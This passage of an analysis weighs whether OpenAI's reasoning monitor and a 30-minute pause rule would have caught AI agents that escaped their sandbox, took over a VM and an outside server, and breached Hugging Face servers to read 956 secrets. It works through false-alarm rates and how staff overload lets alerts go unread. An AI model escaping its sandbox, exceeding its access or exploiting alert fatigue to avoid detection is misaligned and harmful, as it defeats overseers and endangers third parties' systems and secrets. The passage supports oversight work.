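If both 30-minute periods run out, the agents can keep working for an hour. A one-hour delay would have been short enough in July. Agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11 and first ran their own commands there more than 11 hours later. They took almost 13 more hours to gain control of several groups of servers. On July 19, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come well before they read the 956 secrets. Faster agents, or ones that already held the right credentials, might do serious damage within the hour.

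### Would the new monitor have caught it?

According to OpenAI, its current monitor of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 UTC on July 11, the page would have come by early on July 10. This is plausible because on July 9 agents had already gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, got past the network controls and taken over an outside server.

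But OpenAI made this claim about its own product after it knew what to look for, and it does not describe the test behind the claim. Its security staff also already had two alarms before the breach, one two weeks before and the other six days before. A third would have helped only if they had responded differently, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the better monitor.

OpenAI does not report a false-alarm rate either, and extending the monitor to every workload with tools makes that rate much more important. OpenAI does not publish its number of research runs, so the next table assumes a million harmless ones a day. It also assumes that one person spends 30 minutes on each alert that pages them.

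| Share of harmless runs that cause a page | False pages a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 30 minutes |

A team that works around the clock might cope with ten false pages a day. That would require about the false-positive rate Axelsson calculated for his small site in 1999. OpenAI's monitor of coding agents raised moderate alerts for between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 runs. At those rates, a million research runs a day would produce 10 to 100 alerts. Only the most serious alerts lead to a page at any hour, so there should be fewer pages than alerts.

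Research runs could produce more alerts than coding does, though, because models often cheat during training and the monitor is supposed to detect cheating. Most of those alerts would be correct but not urgent, so the severity rating has to keep them from paging anyone.

Hacking tests are even harder to monitor. If 1% of the million runs were hacking tests and the monitor paged someone for 1% of the harmless ones, those tests alone would cause 100 false pages a day. To reduce that to ten, the monitor could page someone for only one harmless hacking test in a thousand. It would probably need a list of the machines each test allows the agent to attack.

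The 30-minute rule makes each false alarm more disruptive. If staff could not clear 20 of each day's 100 false pages in time, they would have to pause 20 legitimate experiments. Researchers would complain, and staff might start clearing alerts on weaker evidence, which would bring back the problem the rule is meant to solve.

OpenAI could test its claim by running the current monitor, with its current thresholds, on all its research runs from May to July and counting the pages. If 5 million runs produced 50 pages, including one for the agents' escape from the sandbox, staff could plausibly have investigated them all. If the runs produced 50,000 pages, staff could easily have left the one about the escape unread.
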